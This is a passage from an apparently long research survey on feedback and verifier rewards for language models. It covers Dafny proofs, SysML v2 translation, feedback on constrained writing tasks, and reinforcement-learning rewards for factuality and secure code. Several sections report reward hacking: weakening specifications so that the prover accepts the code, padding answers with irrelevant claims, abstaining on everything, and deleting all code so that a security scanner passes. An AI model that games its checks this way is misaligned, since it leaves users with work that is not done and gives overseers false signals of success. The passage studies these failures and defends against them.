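The `ensures` line requires only that the result be −1 or a valid position. The function never reads the list, yet it meets this specification on every input. The pass is vacuous because content is missing from the specification rather than from the program.

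Repair can encourage wrong outputs that pass the check, since weakening the specification is often the easiest way to satisfy the prover. Wang, Sun and colleagues tested a version that skipped the diagnosis and let the model rewrite code and specification together after every failure. It proved 80 programs on HumanEval-X, compared with 95 when the diagnosis was included, but only 39 of the 80 had acceptable specifications and 36 were shell-only.

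The result on FM-Bench was more extreme. The simplified version proved 58 programs, but only nine had acceptable specifications. Repair alone can't easily explain so low a number, so the HumanEval-X result is safer evidence. In the full system, 48 of the 61 proofs needed no repair, and at least 43 of those had acceptable specifications. The simplified version supposedly wrote its first drafts the same way and revised only the failures, so it should have kept most of the 43.

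Comparing models by how many programs they prove can also be misleading. On HumanEval-X, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview proved 124 programs in the full system, 29 more than GPT-5.4, but it had only four more proved programs with acceptable specifications.

In an audit, an expert who hadn't seen the checker's verdicts reviewed all 298 specifications and agreed with 290 of its decisions to accept or reject. But the standard was lenient, and a specification could pass by covering only one branch of the request. For instance, it could require only that any position returned really contains `x`, which a function that always returns −1 would satisfy. The 73 successes therefore include specifications that state only part of what the user asked for.

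### Testing the specification

Some of this remainder can be checked by machine. If an obviously wrong program also satisfies the specification, the specification is too weak. *DafnyCert* (2026) tests for this in Dafny by making small changes to a verified program, keeping the changed versions that still verify, and running them to look for evidence that the specification allows different behaviour. Dafny can check this evidence, so nobody has to trust the tool that found it.

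*AxDafny* (2026) fixes the specifications in advance so that the model being tested can't weaken them. To check whether the specifications would accept trivial programs, the researchers automatically generated programs that returned a constant or an empty result for the 234 of 250 tasks where this was possible. None of these programs verified, but a model reviewing all 250 specifications found 14 that didn't match the original problem.

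Simpler structural tests are harder to interpret. In *Verified but Vacuous* (2026), Dafny accepted 99.1% of the HumanEval programs from one system using Claude Opus 4.7, but only 1.9% had a guarantee that referred to a function or condition defined in the specification. The other programs may still be correct and their guarantees meaningful, because a guarantee can state the requirement directly without using a named definition.

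### System models that load

Engineers use SysML v2, a modelling language, to describe the parts of a system and how they connect. LaVoie, Andujar Lugo and colleagues (2026), in *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement*, had four language models translate 151 plain-English descriptions into SysML v2. They used SysIDE, a commercial-grade tool, as the check, and sent its error messages back until no errors remained:

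| Repair rounds | Translations accepted, of 604 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 309 (51.2%) |
| 1 | 510 (84.4%) |
| 2 | 570 (94.4%) |
| 3 | 593 (98.2%) |
| 4 | 602 (99.7%) |
| 7 | 604 (100%) |

Each of the first three rounds fixed about two thirds of the remaining failures. The study did not compare this with fresh attempts, but feedback probably helped, because only 51% of first drafts passed, and fresh attempts on descriptions that had already failed once would probably pass less often.

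SysIDE rejected 60 first drafts that a simple grammar check would have accepted. In one demonstration, a model of a wheel is grammatically correct but calculates the wheel's diameter from the tyre's height, even though it defines only the tyre's width.

The reviser didn't always act on the feedback. Error messages persisted after a round of repair 240 times, and in 155 of those cases SysIDE still flagged exactly the same code.

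LaVoie and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure whether the translations were faithful to the descriptions. A reviser could have fixed the wheel by deleting its diameter, and the tool would have accepted the result. So 100% conformance does not show how accurate the models' content is.

*A System Model Generation Benchmark from Natural Language Requirements* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2025) measures meaning for these same 151 descriptions. It splits each generated system model into atomic claims, such as "this part has this connection", and uses GPT-4.1 to compare them with a system model written by people. The best F1 score was 62%. The language models tested are now old, but their scores show the kind of error that a loading check can't detect. GPT-4.1's own translations had 71% precision but only 46% recall, so they left out more than half of what the reference contained.

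More recent evidence comes from a study of the older, diagram-based form of SysML. Aryashad and Jin (2026), in *A Validated Dataset and Benchmark for Coherent Multi-Diagram SysML Models*, gave three GPT-5.6 models a description of a system and five linked diagrams, one of which they had damaged. If the damage stopped the diagram from rendering, the models also received the error message and restored the original in 98.0 to 99.8% of cases. If the diagram still rendered, there was no message, and the rate fell to between 48.3 and 64.3%. It depended heavily on the kind of damage:

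| Damage to a diagram that still renders | Restored, across the three models |
|---|---|
| Connection redirected | 76–94% |
| Connection reversed | 77–92% |
| Element renamed | 70–84% |
| Two names exchanged | 22–67% |
| Connection deleted | 32–40% |
| Requirement deleted | 8–9% |

Missing content was hardest to restore, perhaps because there is no faulty line to correct. Security scanners also have trouble detecting deleted safety checks. In one case, the researchers removed a requirement about the supply voltage of a brake controller. GPT-5.6 Sol left it missing and reversed a correct link between two other requirements. The scoring may make the problem look worse than it is, because a repair had to match the original exactly, so a restored requirement with slightly different links would count as a failure.

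### How much the judge can recover

The crash-data and C studies report enough detail to compare outputs before and after a judge filters them:

| Judge | Wrong among outputs that passed the tool | Wrong among outputs the judge accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Crash queries, original judge | 55 of 297 (19%) | 33 of 258 (13%) |
| Crash queries, checklist judge | 55 of 297 (19%) | 51 of 290 (18%) |
| C specifications, checker | 51 of 298 (17%) | 4 of 247 (2%) |

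The starting error rates were similar, but the C checker removed almost all of the errors and the crash judges removed few. This is partly because the C checker used a lenient standard. Its task was also easier, since it compared two written statements clause by clause and fixed rules determined the final verdict. The crash judge was a small model that had to work out what the question meant and whether the query computed it.

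The judge matters less if rules can catch some of the remaining errors. Zhu and colleagues included a rule that a breakdown by season should have at most four groups, which the monthly query would violate. But their rules also flagged legitimate results, such as a count that really was zero.

*Automated Semantic Fault Localization in SysML v2* (Al-Shami, Vepsäläinen and colleagues, 2026) uses physical rules about which connections and units are compatible in vehicles to plant errors that the SysML v2 compiler accepts, such as a total mass defined as a force. Two small coding models repaired fewer than 3% of these errors, even with the relevant rules in the prompt. After training on similar errors, they repaired more than 91%. The test errors came from the same generator as the training errors, so engineers' own mistakes may be harder to fix. But a program that applied the rules directly could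 detect a mass defined as a force every time, without a judge.

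## What models do with correct feedback

When a refinement loop fails, either the verifier gave a bad report or the reviser failed to act on a good one. To study the reviser alone, researchers need tasks where the verifier is always right and reports every remaining error. In the earlier notation, *d* is then 1 and *f* is 0, so only a low repair rate *r* can limit the loop's performance.

### Exact reports on simple writing tasks

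Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, set writing tasks that a short program can check:

- **Exact length:** the text must have a given number of words and include three to five given words or phrases.
- **Lexical:** given words must appear in the text, stand at given positions or end given sentences.
- **Compositional:** the text must have a given number of sentences while avoiding certain words or keeping each sentence within length limits.

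After each draft, the program listed every remaining violation. It might report that the text has 112 words instead of 120, that the model should add eight, and that one phrase is missing. The researchers gave 19 models 480 tasks of each kind, with up to eight revisions per task. These are some of the success rates:

| Model | Exact length, first draft | Exact length, final | Lexical, final | Compositional, final |
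|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3% | 99.0% | 98.8% | 99.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.7% | 96.2% | 82.3% | 99.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5% | 79.4% | 50.8% | 97.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.8% | 68.5% | 58.8% | 99.8% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 2.9% | 43.0% | 65.4% | 98.5% |
| Qwen3 14B | 2.3% | 15.6% | 43.3% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.2% | 1.5% | 24.2% | 26.5% |

Average success across the three kinds of task ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two strongest models almost always succeeded, so on these tasks mostly weaker models have trouble using correct feedback. Size and age don't fully explain which models struggle; Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, had a higher average than the much newer Qwen3.7 Plus. The small Qwen3 models might have done better with step-by-step thinking, which gives a model room to count words. The researchers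 turned it off wherever they could in the models they ran themselves.

The study did not compare revision with fresh attempts, but the first-draft success rates put an upper limit on what fresh attempts could have achieved. GPT-5.6 Sol hit the exact length in 5.2% of first drafts. At that rate, nine independent attempts would succeed on at most about 38% of the tasks, whereas a first draft and eight revisions succeeded on 99.6%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the limit is 27% and the actual figure 79.4%. These margins are much larger than those Yen and colleagues found for code, probably because a model rarely hits an exact word count by luck and the feedback gives the exact distance to it. For Qwen3 14B, however, the limit is 19% and the actual figure 15.6%, so perfect feedback may have helped it no more than starting again would have.

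### The same draft and the same request

A weak model might fail only because it starts from a worse draft. To test this, the researchers had different models revise identical first drafts on 240 of the exact-length tasks:

| Who wrote the first draft | Success with Llama 3.1 8B revising | Success with another model revising |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2% | Gemma 2 9B 33.8%, Qwen3 14B 17.1%, GLM-4 9B 12.9% |
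| Gemma 2 9B | 81.2% | Gemma 2 9B 25.4% |
| Qwen3 14B | 84.6% | Qwen3 14B 15.8% |
| GLM-4 9B | 85.4% | GLM-4 9B 8.3% |

The gaps remained, so they come from revising, not drafting. Llama even did better with the other models' drafts than with its own.

The next experiment tested single revisions. The researchers asked ten models to lengthen or shorten fixed texts by 1 to 50 words, then plotted the median change in length against the requested change. Perfect revisions would fall on a straight diagonal line. Qwen3 30B-A3B's median change was zero for every request from removing ten words to adding twenty. Qwen3 32B removed too many words when asked to cut and added too few when asked to add.

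Training a base model to follow instructions changed these habits differently across models. It raised the share of edits in the right direction from 30.7% to 90.1% for Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 39.1% to 47.4% for Qwen3 8B. The share of Qwen's edits that increased the error fell from 47.3% to 14.2%, partly because it left the word count unchanged more often.

Good single steps don't guarantee success. Gemma 2 9B followed the diagonal fairly closely but finished only 29.6% of the exact-length tasks, where a text that is two words off still fails. The curves also predict behavior in a real loop poorly. A model's own curve predicted the size of its edits with an average error of 15.5 words, compared with 17.5 for a curve shared by all models. For six of the nine models tested, predicting no change was more accurate than using the model's own curve.

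### Returning to a rejected draft

The model resubmitted an earlier draft word for word in 84.8% of failed exact-length loops, 78.7% of failed lexical loops and 90.2% of failed compositional loops. The last three drafts were identical in about half of the exact-length and lexical failures and in 71% of the compositional ones.

The smaller models always chose the most probable next token, which encourages repetition. But when the researchers tried random sampling with three of these models on 60 tasks, success rates hardly changed. Extra rounds also rarely helped. When 144 failed loops were continued to round 32, only 12 succeeded, 10 of them Llama's.

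Old drafts in the prompt might tempt a model to copy them. To find out, Jiang, Liu and colleagues took 203 exact-length loops in which Llama 3.1 8B or GLM-4 9B had just repeated a draft, and continued each one twice. One continuation kept the whole dialogue, and the other kept only the task, the current draft and the current report:

| Effect of clearing the dialogue | Llama 3.1 8B (83 loops) | GLM-4 9B (120 loops) |
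|---|---|---|
| Next draft is new | +42.2 points | +49.2 points |
| Edit goes in the right direction | +32.5 points | +25.0 points |
| Final success | 10.8% to 21.7% | 3.3% to 8.3% |

Clearing the dialogue stopped the models from repeating themselves, but most of them then wrote new output that was still wrong. Llama's gain amounts to nine loops, which could be chance. On the other kinds of task, with three other models, clearing the dialogue sometimes made repetition more likely. It changed final success by between −1.4 and +6.2 points in eight of nine groups, and the ninth group had only 11 loops.

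### Critiques written with the answer in view

A word count is easy to report and act on, but errors of fact and reasoning need an explanation. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to make that explanation as good as possible in *Feedback Friction*. They gave GPT-4.1 mini the correct answer, and the full solution where one existed, before it criticised a model's wrong answer. A filter hid the final answer if the critique included it. The model that had answered wrongly then tried again, for up to ten rounds.

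Accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. On problems from AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition, even the best models ended 15 to 25 points below the score they would have reached by acting on every sound critique. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the shortfall was 3 to 8 points.

OpenAI's o4-mini sorted the errors that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking, still made at the end. It attributed 63 to 100% of them to "feedback resistance", meaning that the critique was clear and accurate but the model didn't follow it. It attributed most of the rest to faulty critiques, which accounted for up to 31% of the errors on one set of exam questions. So a critic that knows the answer can still explain an error badly, a risk that doesn't arise with a word counter.

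The label "resistance" probably covers more than one problem. It accounted for 72% of the remaining errors on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, but a model that doesn't know a name can't always work it out from a critique that withholds it. In ordinary factual refinement, the evidence usually contains the right name or date, so these results are weak evidence of how well a model would copy in a correction. In mathematics, a critique can point to the faulty step, and a model that repeats the step has failed to use information it was given. Both versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet became nearly perfect at multiplying five-digit numbers with such critiques. On an unfamiliar variant of multiplication, no model got above 20%, although the critiques were also worse there.

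Multiple-choice questions give the clearest evidence that models resist correct feedback. With four options, a model that never repeats a rejected answer must be right by its fourth attempt, yet models often kept returning to one or two options that had already been rejected. In a further test, two Llama 4 models generated 25 answers per round, and any that had already been rejected were discarded. This raised accuracy, but it still fell short of what full use of the feedback would allow. Neither a model's confidence nor its familiarity with the subject predicted which questions it would get stuck on, and these differed between models.

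All of these models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025. The scores of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 on the writing tasks suggest that newer models may act on correct feedback more often, but adding eight words is a much simpler correction than finding a new approach to a proof.

### A bare "wrong" or a detailed report

A fair test of whether more detailed feedback helps would give one model feedback on the same errors at several levels of detail, and compare each level with repeated sampling. According to Jiang, Liu and colleagues, Stechly and colleagues used this design in 2025 for arithmetic, graph colouring and planning. More recent comparisons tend to vary something besides the level of detail.

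*Feedback Friction* is a fairly close test of what critiques add, because the same models were also told only that their answer was wrong. Llama 4 Maverick solved 14 of the 30 AIME problems with this bare verdict and 22 with critiques. Its GPQA score was 85.9% with the bare verdict and 96.5% with critiques. Two other Llama models solved eight and ten more AIME problems with critiques. However, the critic had read the solution, so its critiques may have included part of it as well as the location of the error.

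**Locating an error without knowing the answer.** Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors*, avoided this problem. Their tool, LORIS, asks a model for the loop invariants that a prover needs. One of their examples contains this loop, with `a` starting at 0:

```c
for (j = 1; j <= m; j++) {
    if (unknown()) a++;
    else a--;
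}
```

The task is to prove that `a` ends between −*m* and *m*. GPT-4o correctly proposed that `a` always lies between −(*j* − 1) and *j* − 1, but it did not state that *j* never exceeds *m* + 1. When the researchers told it only that its invariants were correct but insufficient, it replaced its correct invariant with the conclusion it was supposed to prove.

LORIS instead asks the model to explain why its invariants should be enough. It translates each step of the explanation into a logical formula, which a solver tests. Here the solver rejected the step from "*j* is greater than *m*" to "*j* equals *m* + 1". After GPT-4o received this specific feedback, it added the missing limit and the proof succeeded.

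With GPT-4.1, LORIS succeeded in 93.1% of runs on 460 C programs, compared with 84.6% for LaM4Inv and 84.9% for Clause2Inv. However, those two tools report counterexamples (particular values that break an invariant) rather than bare verdicts, and they also assemble the final answer differently. LORIS used two to four times as many tokens per success as they did. With the weaker GPT-4o-mini, its lead over Clause2Inv disappeared (81.9% versus 82.6%).

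Some of the located errors were not real. When Li and colleagues checked 108 translated steps by hand, 83.3% were faithful to the model's explanation. A bad translation can lead the model to try to fix an error it didn't make, but it can't produce a false success, because a separate prover checks the final invariants.

Precise reports also failed to help when the model's overall understanding was wrong. In one program, GPT-4.1 treated a branch that can never run as reachable, and after feedback it tried to repair its reasoning about that branch instead of ruling the branch out. In another case, the model weakened or deleted a failed invariant, which left too little to prove the result.

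**Errors in translated mathematics.** Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *FormalRx*, compared reports on mathematical statements that a model had translated from English into Lean. In one mistranslation, a problem about the numbers from 1 to 100 became a statement about 0 to 99. A bare verdict shows only that the translation is wrong, while a FormalRx report also includes the type of error, the faulty code and a proposed correction.

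The model wrote eight translations for each of 100 problems and then had three rounds of revision. With FormalRx reports, the number of problems with at least one correct translation rose from 42 to 49. With only verdicts from another verifier, LeanScorer, it rose from 42 to 44. Wang, Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to the richer feedback, but FormalRx also sent back many more problems in every round, which gave the model more attempts. Even without feedback, going from four translations per problem to eight raised the number solved from 35 to 42, as large a gain as three rounds of FormalRx reports produced. The proposed corrections also make the comparison harder to interpret, since the model could simply copy them.

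These results are easier to reconcile if we consider what information the extra detail gave the model. In Yen and colleagues' experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 could improve its code after receiving only a verdict because it could find the bug itself. A critique drawn from a worked solution supplies ideas the model may lack, which fits the large gains on AIME. Showing the model where its error is gives it more information than a verdict but less than such a critique, and the LORIS results suggest that this adds several points if the model is strong enough to work out the correction.

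### Being told which requirements failed

Open-ended tasks have no compiler, but a list of requirements can play a similar part. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *RefineBench*, collected 1,000 problems, including law exam questions, humanities essays and mathematics, each with a checklist of about ten items. GPT-4.1 judged every answer against the list, and an answer passed only if it satisfied every item. The table shows the share that passed after five turns:

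| What the model received after its first answer | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| (First answer) | 4.7% | 29.5% |
| Only a request to refine | 4.6% | 31.3% |
| The whole checklist, without verdicts | 48.2% | 75.8% |
| The items it had failed | 69.7% | 94.7% |

About two thirds of the gain came from seeing the criteria, and knowing which items had failed added roughly another 20 points. This agrees with Yen and colleagues' finding that a critique helped only when the critic had the grading list. In both studies, the criteria can reveal part of the answer. Language models wrote most of the RefineBench checklists from reference answers, and the researchers then edited them.

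Guided revision raised Claude Opus 4.1 from 18.7% to 98.4%, and o3-mini reached 98.2%. Lee and colleagues describe guided revision as nearly perfect for large models, but GPT-5 reached only 79.0% despite much better first answers, Llama 3.1 405B reached 64.9%, and Llama 4 Maverick reached 59.2%. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B reached 30.1%. Writing a good first answer and acting on criticism again look like separate skills, although a 10,000-token limit may have lowered the scores of some reasoning models.

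When the researchers showed the models only half of the checklist, the models addressed those items but still struggled with the rest. A user who points out two of four faults will therefore probably find the other two in the next version.

### Editing the old answer or starting again

Instead of editing a rejected answer, a reviser can write a new one, with or without the feedback. Han, Buntine and Shareghi (2025), in *VerifiAgent*, tested the simplest version, which samples new answers until a verifier accepts one. Their verifier is a model that solves the problem with tools such as a code interpreter and compares the results. On a set of mathematics problems, this raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 69.4% to 78.0%, using an average of 1.8 answers per problem. Taking the most common of ten answers gave 73.5%.

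That result used o1-mini, a stronger math model, as the verifier, so some of the gain came from o1-mini's ability to solve the problems. Accuracy reached 74.0% when GPT-4o checked its own answers. When GPT-4o checked answers from the stronger o3-mini, accuracy rose only from 87.9% to 88.3%.

A model can use feedback in a fresh attempt, without seeing its old answer, only if the feedback makes sense on its own. A failed checklist item or a missing fact does, so the model can apply it without the old answer there to copy. "Add eight words" or a line number is meaningless without the draft. The old answer can still be useful. İşcan's small models made better use of facts from the tests when they could also see the program that had failed.

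## The two kinds of signal as training rewards

A model that makes poor use of feedback while revising may still learn from it in training. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt many tasks, scores each attempt, and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. The score, called the reward, can come from a verifier, but training will also make any shortcut that earns the reward more common.

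### How a verdict changes the weights

Most of the experiments below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes several outputs for the same prompt, the verifier scores each one, and the method compares each score with the group's average. The result is the output's advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It usually also penalizes the model for drifting too far from the original model.

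Suppose a model writes four versions of a function and only the first passes the tests, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The version that passed gets an advantage of +1.73, and each of the others gets −0.58. If all four fail or all four pass, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

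Such groups are common when a task is very hard or very easy. If each attempt passes with probability *p*, the chance that all four get the same reward is *p*⁴ + (1 − *p*)⁴. This is 12.5% when *p* is 0.5, but 81% when *p* is 0.05. In *Secure and Useful Models are Reasonable*, Naik, Xie and colleagues found that 87.5% of their prompts produced no advantage when they trained a model to refuse harmful requests and write secure code.

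### Partial credit for unfinished proofs

One remedy is to reward partial success. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, did this for Dafny, which reports each statement it couldn't prove. The reward was the weighted share of the required statements that Dafny could prove, plus a large bonus for a complete proof. These are the shares of unseen tasks that a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model solved on DafnyBench:

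| Training | Adding a proof to a program | Writing the program and the proof |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 66.1% |
| Imitating reference solutions | 60.9% | 53.2% |
| All-or-nothing reward | 75.2% | 71.0% |
| Partial credit | 76.7% | 93.5% |

Partial credit made little difference on the easier-to-score task but added more than 22 points on the other. Ma and colleagues attribute this to groups in which every attempt fails, since partial credit can still rank the failures. On the second task, each run also used a helper model, trained with the same kind of reward, to finish proofs. Without the helper, the partial-credit run still reached 88.7%. The scores are probably a little high, because the researchers chose each run's best checkpoint using the same tasks they report.

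A model rewarded for partial proofs could cheat by adding trivial invariants and getting credit for proving them, or by weakening the specification until almost any program satisfies it. To prevent this, the researchers fixed the number of required statements before the model started and compared the submitted specification with the original. A complete proof without cheating scored between 2 and 3, and an unfinished one between 0 and 1. A program that verified only because the model had changed the specification scored between −1 and 0. One that told Dafny to assume what it was supposed to prove scored −2 or less, below the −1.5 for submitting nothing.

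### One point for an answer without contradictions

For factual answers, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, took the opposite approach and gave no partial credit. Their Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward is 1 if a verifier finds no contradiction between the answer and a set of retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise, so one wrong date in a biography reduces the reward to 0.

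The researchers trained the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 on real user requests that called for facts. For each request, they collected up to ten web pages in advance. During training, a keyword search picked out eight passages related to the model's answer, and Qwen3-32B compared these with the answer as a whole. Because it didn't split the answer into claims, this check ran two to four times faster than VeriScore, which they used as a continuous reward for comparison.

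The first two columns of the table show errors, so lower is better. "Long answers" gives the share of claims that the evidence didn't support, averaged over biographies and a wider range of topics. "Short answers" gives the share of wrong answers, averaged over GPQA and PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure subjects, when the models were free to say "I don't know". AlpacaEval uses a model to judge answers to general requests, and the last column averages ten tests of general skills, including AlpacaEval:

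| Model and reward | Long answers | Short answers | AlpacaEval | General skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| VeriScore reward | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Binary reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 66.2% | 68.7% | 41.7 | 58.7 |
| VeriScore reward | 46.9% | 62.2% | 38.4 | 57.5 |
| Binary reward | 37.7% | 41.9% | 43.0 | 58.2 |

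For the 8B model, the binary reward cut unsupported claims in long answers from 61.9% to 37.5%, which Chen and colleagues report as a relative fall of 39.3%. The VeriScore reward did almost as well on this measure, but it lowered the AlpacaEval score by 12.5 points, while the binary reward lowered it by less than one point. With the 4B model, the binary reward led by more on long answers, and the VeriScore reward did less damage to general skills.

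The researchers planned to stop training if the score on any test of general skills fell by more than 10%, which helps explain why training preserved these skills. But the AlpacaEval score of the 8B model trained with VeriScore fell by 23%. If the researchers didn't apply the rule to that run, the comparison is biased towards the binary reward.

Most of the improvement came from omitting doubtful claims. After training with the binary reward, the 8B model's biographies contained an average of 13.6 claims instead of 30.0, while the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 before and 8.6 after).

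### Why withholding partial credit may help

Suppose the reward is factual precision, and seven of the ten claims in the Armstrong biography are supported. The model could add ten safe statements, such as that Armstrong was a musician, and raise precision from 70% to 85% without correcting his birth year. Under the binary reward, the padded biography would still score zero. Chen and colleagues found that the model trained with VeriScore tended towards irrelevant truths and vague generalities.

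This kind of padding doesn't work on the Dafny reward, because the task determines how many statements need proof. In a factual answer, the model controls the number of claims. Partial credit therefore seems safer when the model can't change the list of things to check.

A yes-or-no score isn't enough by itself, because general performance still suffered when the researchers turned VeriScore into a binary reward with a threshold of 0.5. As with any all-or-nothing rule, a correct answer also loses its whole reward over a single false alarm.

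Results with the binary reward were less encouraging in *Only Say What You Know*, where another group used it as a baseline. The paper measured F1@*K*, which increases with both precision and the number of supported claims. Across five sets of prompts, the average rose from 61.5 to 68.1 for Llama-3.1-8B, but barely changed for Qwen3-8B (65.6 to 65.8) and fell slightly for Qwen3-4B (60.6 to 59.7). The different metric doesn't easily explain the poor Qwen results. If *K* is 20, the claim counts that Chen and colleagues report for biographies imply a rise in F1 from about 35 to 51, whereas the other group's biography score for Qwen3-8B rose only from 39.9 to 40.1. *Only Say What You Know* promotes a rival method, and differences in training prompts or settings may have affected its baseline results.

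A stricter all-or-nothing reward can remove useful content as well. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, gave a point only if an answer had no unsupported or contradicted sentence. They compared this with a reward for covering a list of key points written for each question, and with a mixture of the two that also included a small reward for relevance. These are the results for Qwen3-4B:

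| Reward | Answers with no unsupported sentence | Coverage of key points | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 |
| Support only | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 |
| Key points only | 9.7% | 54.6% | 36.0 |
| Mixture | 27.3% | 49.9% | 24.9 |

With the support-only reward, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model cut its claims from 19.4 to 8.6 per answer and lost more than half of its coverage. Chen and colleagues' reward is more lenient because it doesn't penalize a true claim that the retrieved pages omit. The mixture improved both support and coverage, but a person or model has to write the list of key points first.

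### What "I don't know" earns

The answer "I don't know" can't contradict any document, so the binary reward gives it the same full point as a correct answer. Chen and colleagues intended this, because if a correct answer scored 1 and both a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance scored 0, a guess could raise the score but never lower it.

The 8B model rarely abstained before training. Afterwards, it abstained on 55.2% of PopQA questions, and its accuracy on those it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. Wrong answers fell from 71.2% of all questions to 26.8%, while correct ones fell only from about 20% to 18%. When the researchers told the model to make its best guess on every question, it scored 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training, so it hadn't lost factual knowledge.

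However, the reward doesn't encourage a model to answer when it knows the answer. If the model is right with probability *p*, answering earns *p* on average and abstaining earns 1, so abstaining is always at least as good. The model keeps answering because of the penalty for drifting from the original model. When Chen and colleagues set this penalty to 0.001 in a test, the model earned its reward with short, uninformative answers. Raising the penalty to 0.003 prevented this.

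An obvious fix is to give 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, so that a model gains on average by answering whenever it is more than 50% sure. *KARL* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed into abstaining under this scheme too. The way GRPO compares rewards within a group helps explain why. If three attempts at a hard question are wrong and one abstains, the rewards are −1, −1, −1 and 0. GRPO subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, which gives the abstention an advantage of +1.73, the same as the one correct program got in the earlier group of four. Many such groups can teach the model to abstain on everything. Every attempt then gets the same reward, so learning stops.

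*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) instead varies the reward for abstaining from question to question. It first estimates how often the model answers each question correctly, then gives a larger reward for abstaining on questions the model usually gets wrong. An adjustment lowers the reward if the model starts refusing too often. The method requires training questions with known answers, which are much easier to collect for trivia than for questions that need long answers.

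### Five other methods on one benchmark

Published gains in factuality are hard to compare because each method was evaluated with its own model, data and metric. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) reproduced five methods and then trained all of them on Llama-3.1-8B. They did not test the Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward, so their results neither confirm nor refute its reported gains.

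The five methods reward different things:

- **FLAME** learns from pairs of answers that it ranks by factual precision.
- **FactAlign** learns from whole answers and single sentences labelled good or bad.
- **KnowRL** rewards correct short answers and gives some credit for admitting ignorance.
- **FactGRPO** rewards precision and the number of supported claims. The continuous VeriScore reward in the Qwen3 experiments came from this method.
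- **FAITH** estimates whether the model knows an answer, puts that estimate in the prompt, and rewards it for answering or refusing accordingly.

The table gives results on about 490 biographies and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions:

| Method | Claims per biography | Precision | Precision, irrelevant claims removed | TruthfulQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 41.6% |
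| FLAME | 23.5 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 42.4% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 43.5% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 40.3% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 23.1% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 17.0% |

No method significantly beat the untrained model overall, on these tests or on two others. Two individual measures improved significantly, both calculated after removing irrelevant claims. FAITH's precision rose because its answers contained almost nothing, and FactGRPO's F1 score on biographies rose from 0.325 to 0.342.

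Amatya and colleagues attribute much of this to what the rewards encourage. The main part of FactGRPO's reward is *S*/(1 + *T*), where *S* is the number of supported claims and *T* the total. At 50% precision, an answer with four claims scores 0.40 and one with 20 claims scores 0.48, so longer answers get a higher reward even when they are no more accurate. True claims also count equally whether or not they are relevant to the question. FAITH's training used short reference answers and counted a response as correct if the reference contained it, which encouraged one-word answers. KnowRL's reward required a fixed format that the model never produced on open-ended requests, and its biographies became longer and less precise.

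Removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 points for every method that wrote long answers. The untrained model lost about 7 points on biographies and 13 on a second set of requests, so these drops don't show that training caused the irrelevant claims. The measured drops may also be too large, because a human audit found that only 55% of the claims the relevance filter removed were irrelevant.

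The reproduction did not fully test every method. It trained each method once, using small add-on weights instead of changing the whole model, and most of the original papers used more training. FactGRPO got only a tenth of its published training, so its poor result is weak evidence about the full method. In FAITH's original setting, reinforcement learning produced an average gain of 0.33 points in the reproduction, compared with 1.20 in the published results. *FAITH* (2026) also reports that its graded reward beat a simple right-or-wrong reward on Llama3-8B, but by less than one point. Differences this small could easily disappear in another run.

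### Scanner verdicts and the deleted program

Scanners are attractive as rewards because they need few resources. According to *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026), a static checker can give code a graded score without running it or using a reference solution.

Naik and colleagues trained a model to repair insecure Python for a competition that Amazon ran in 2025. At first, the training reward was 1 if Amazon's CodeGuru scanner found no flaw in the repair, 0 if it found one, and −1 if the model returned no valid code. The model quickly learned to get the full reward with trivial fixes, such as deleting all the code.

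The researchers then tried several ways to make the model preserve the program's function. The table shows how many insecure programs from the competition the scanner passed after repair, and the average length of the model's response in tokens:

| Protection | Programs passed | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to a reference repair | 58.5% | 522 |
| Quality score from a judge model | 82.0% | 1,122 |
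| Judge and a limit on reasoning length | 88.0% | 948 |
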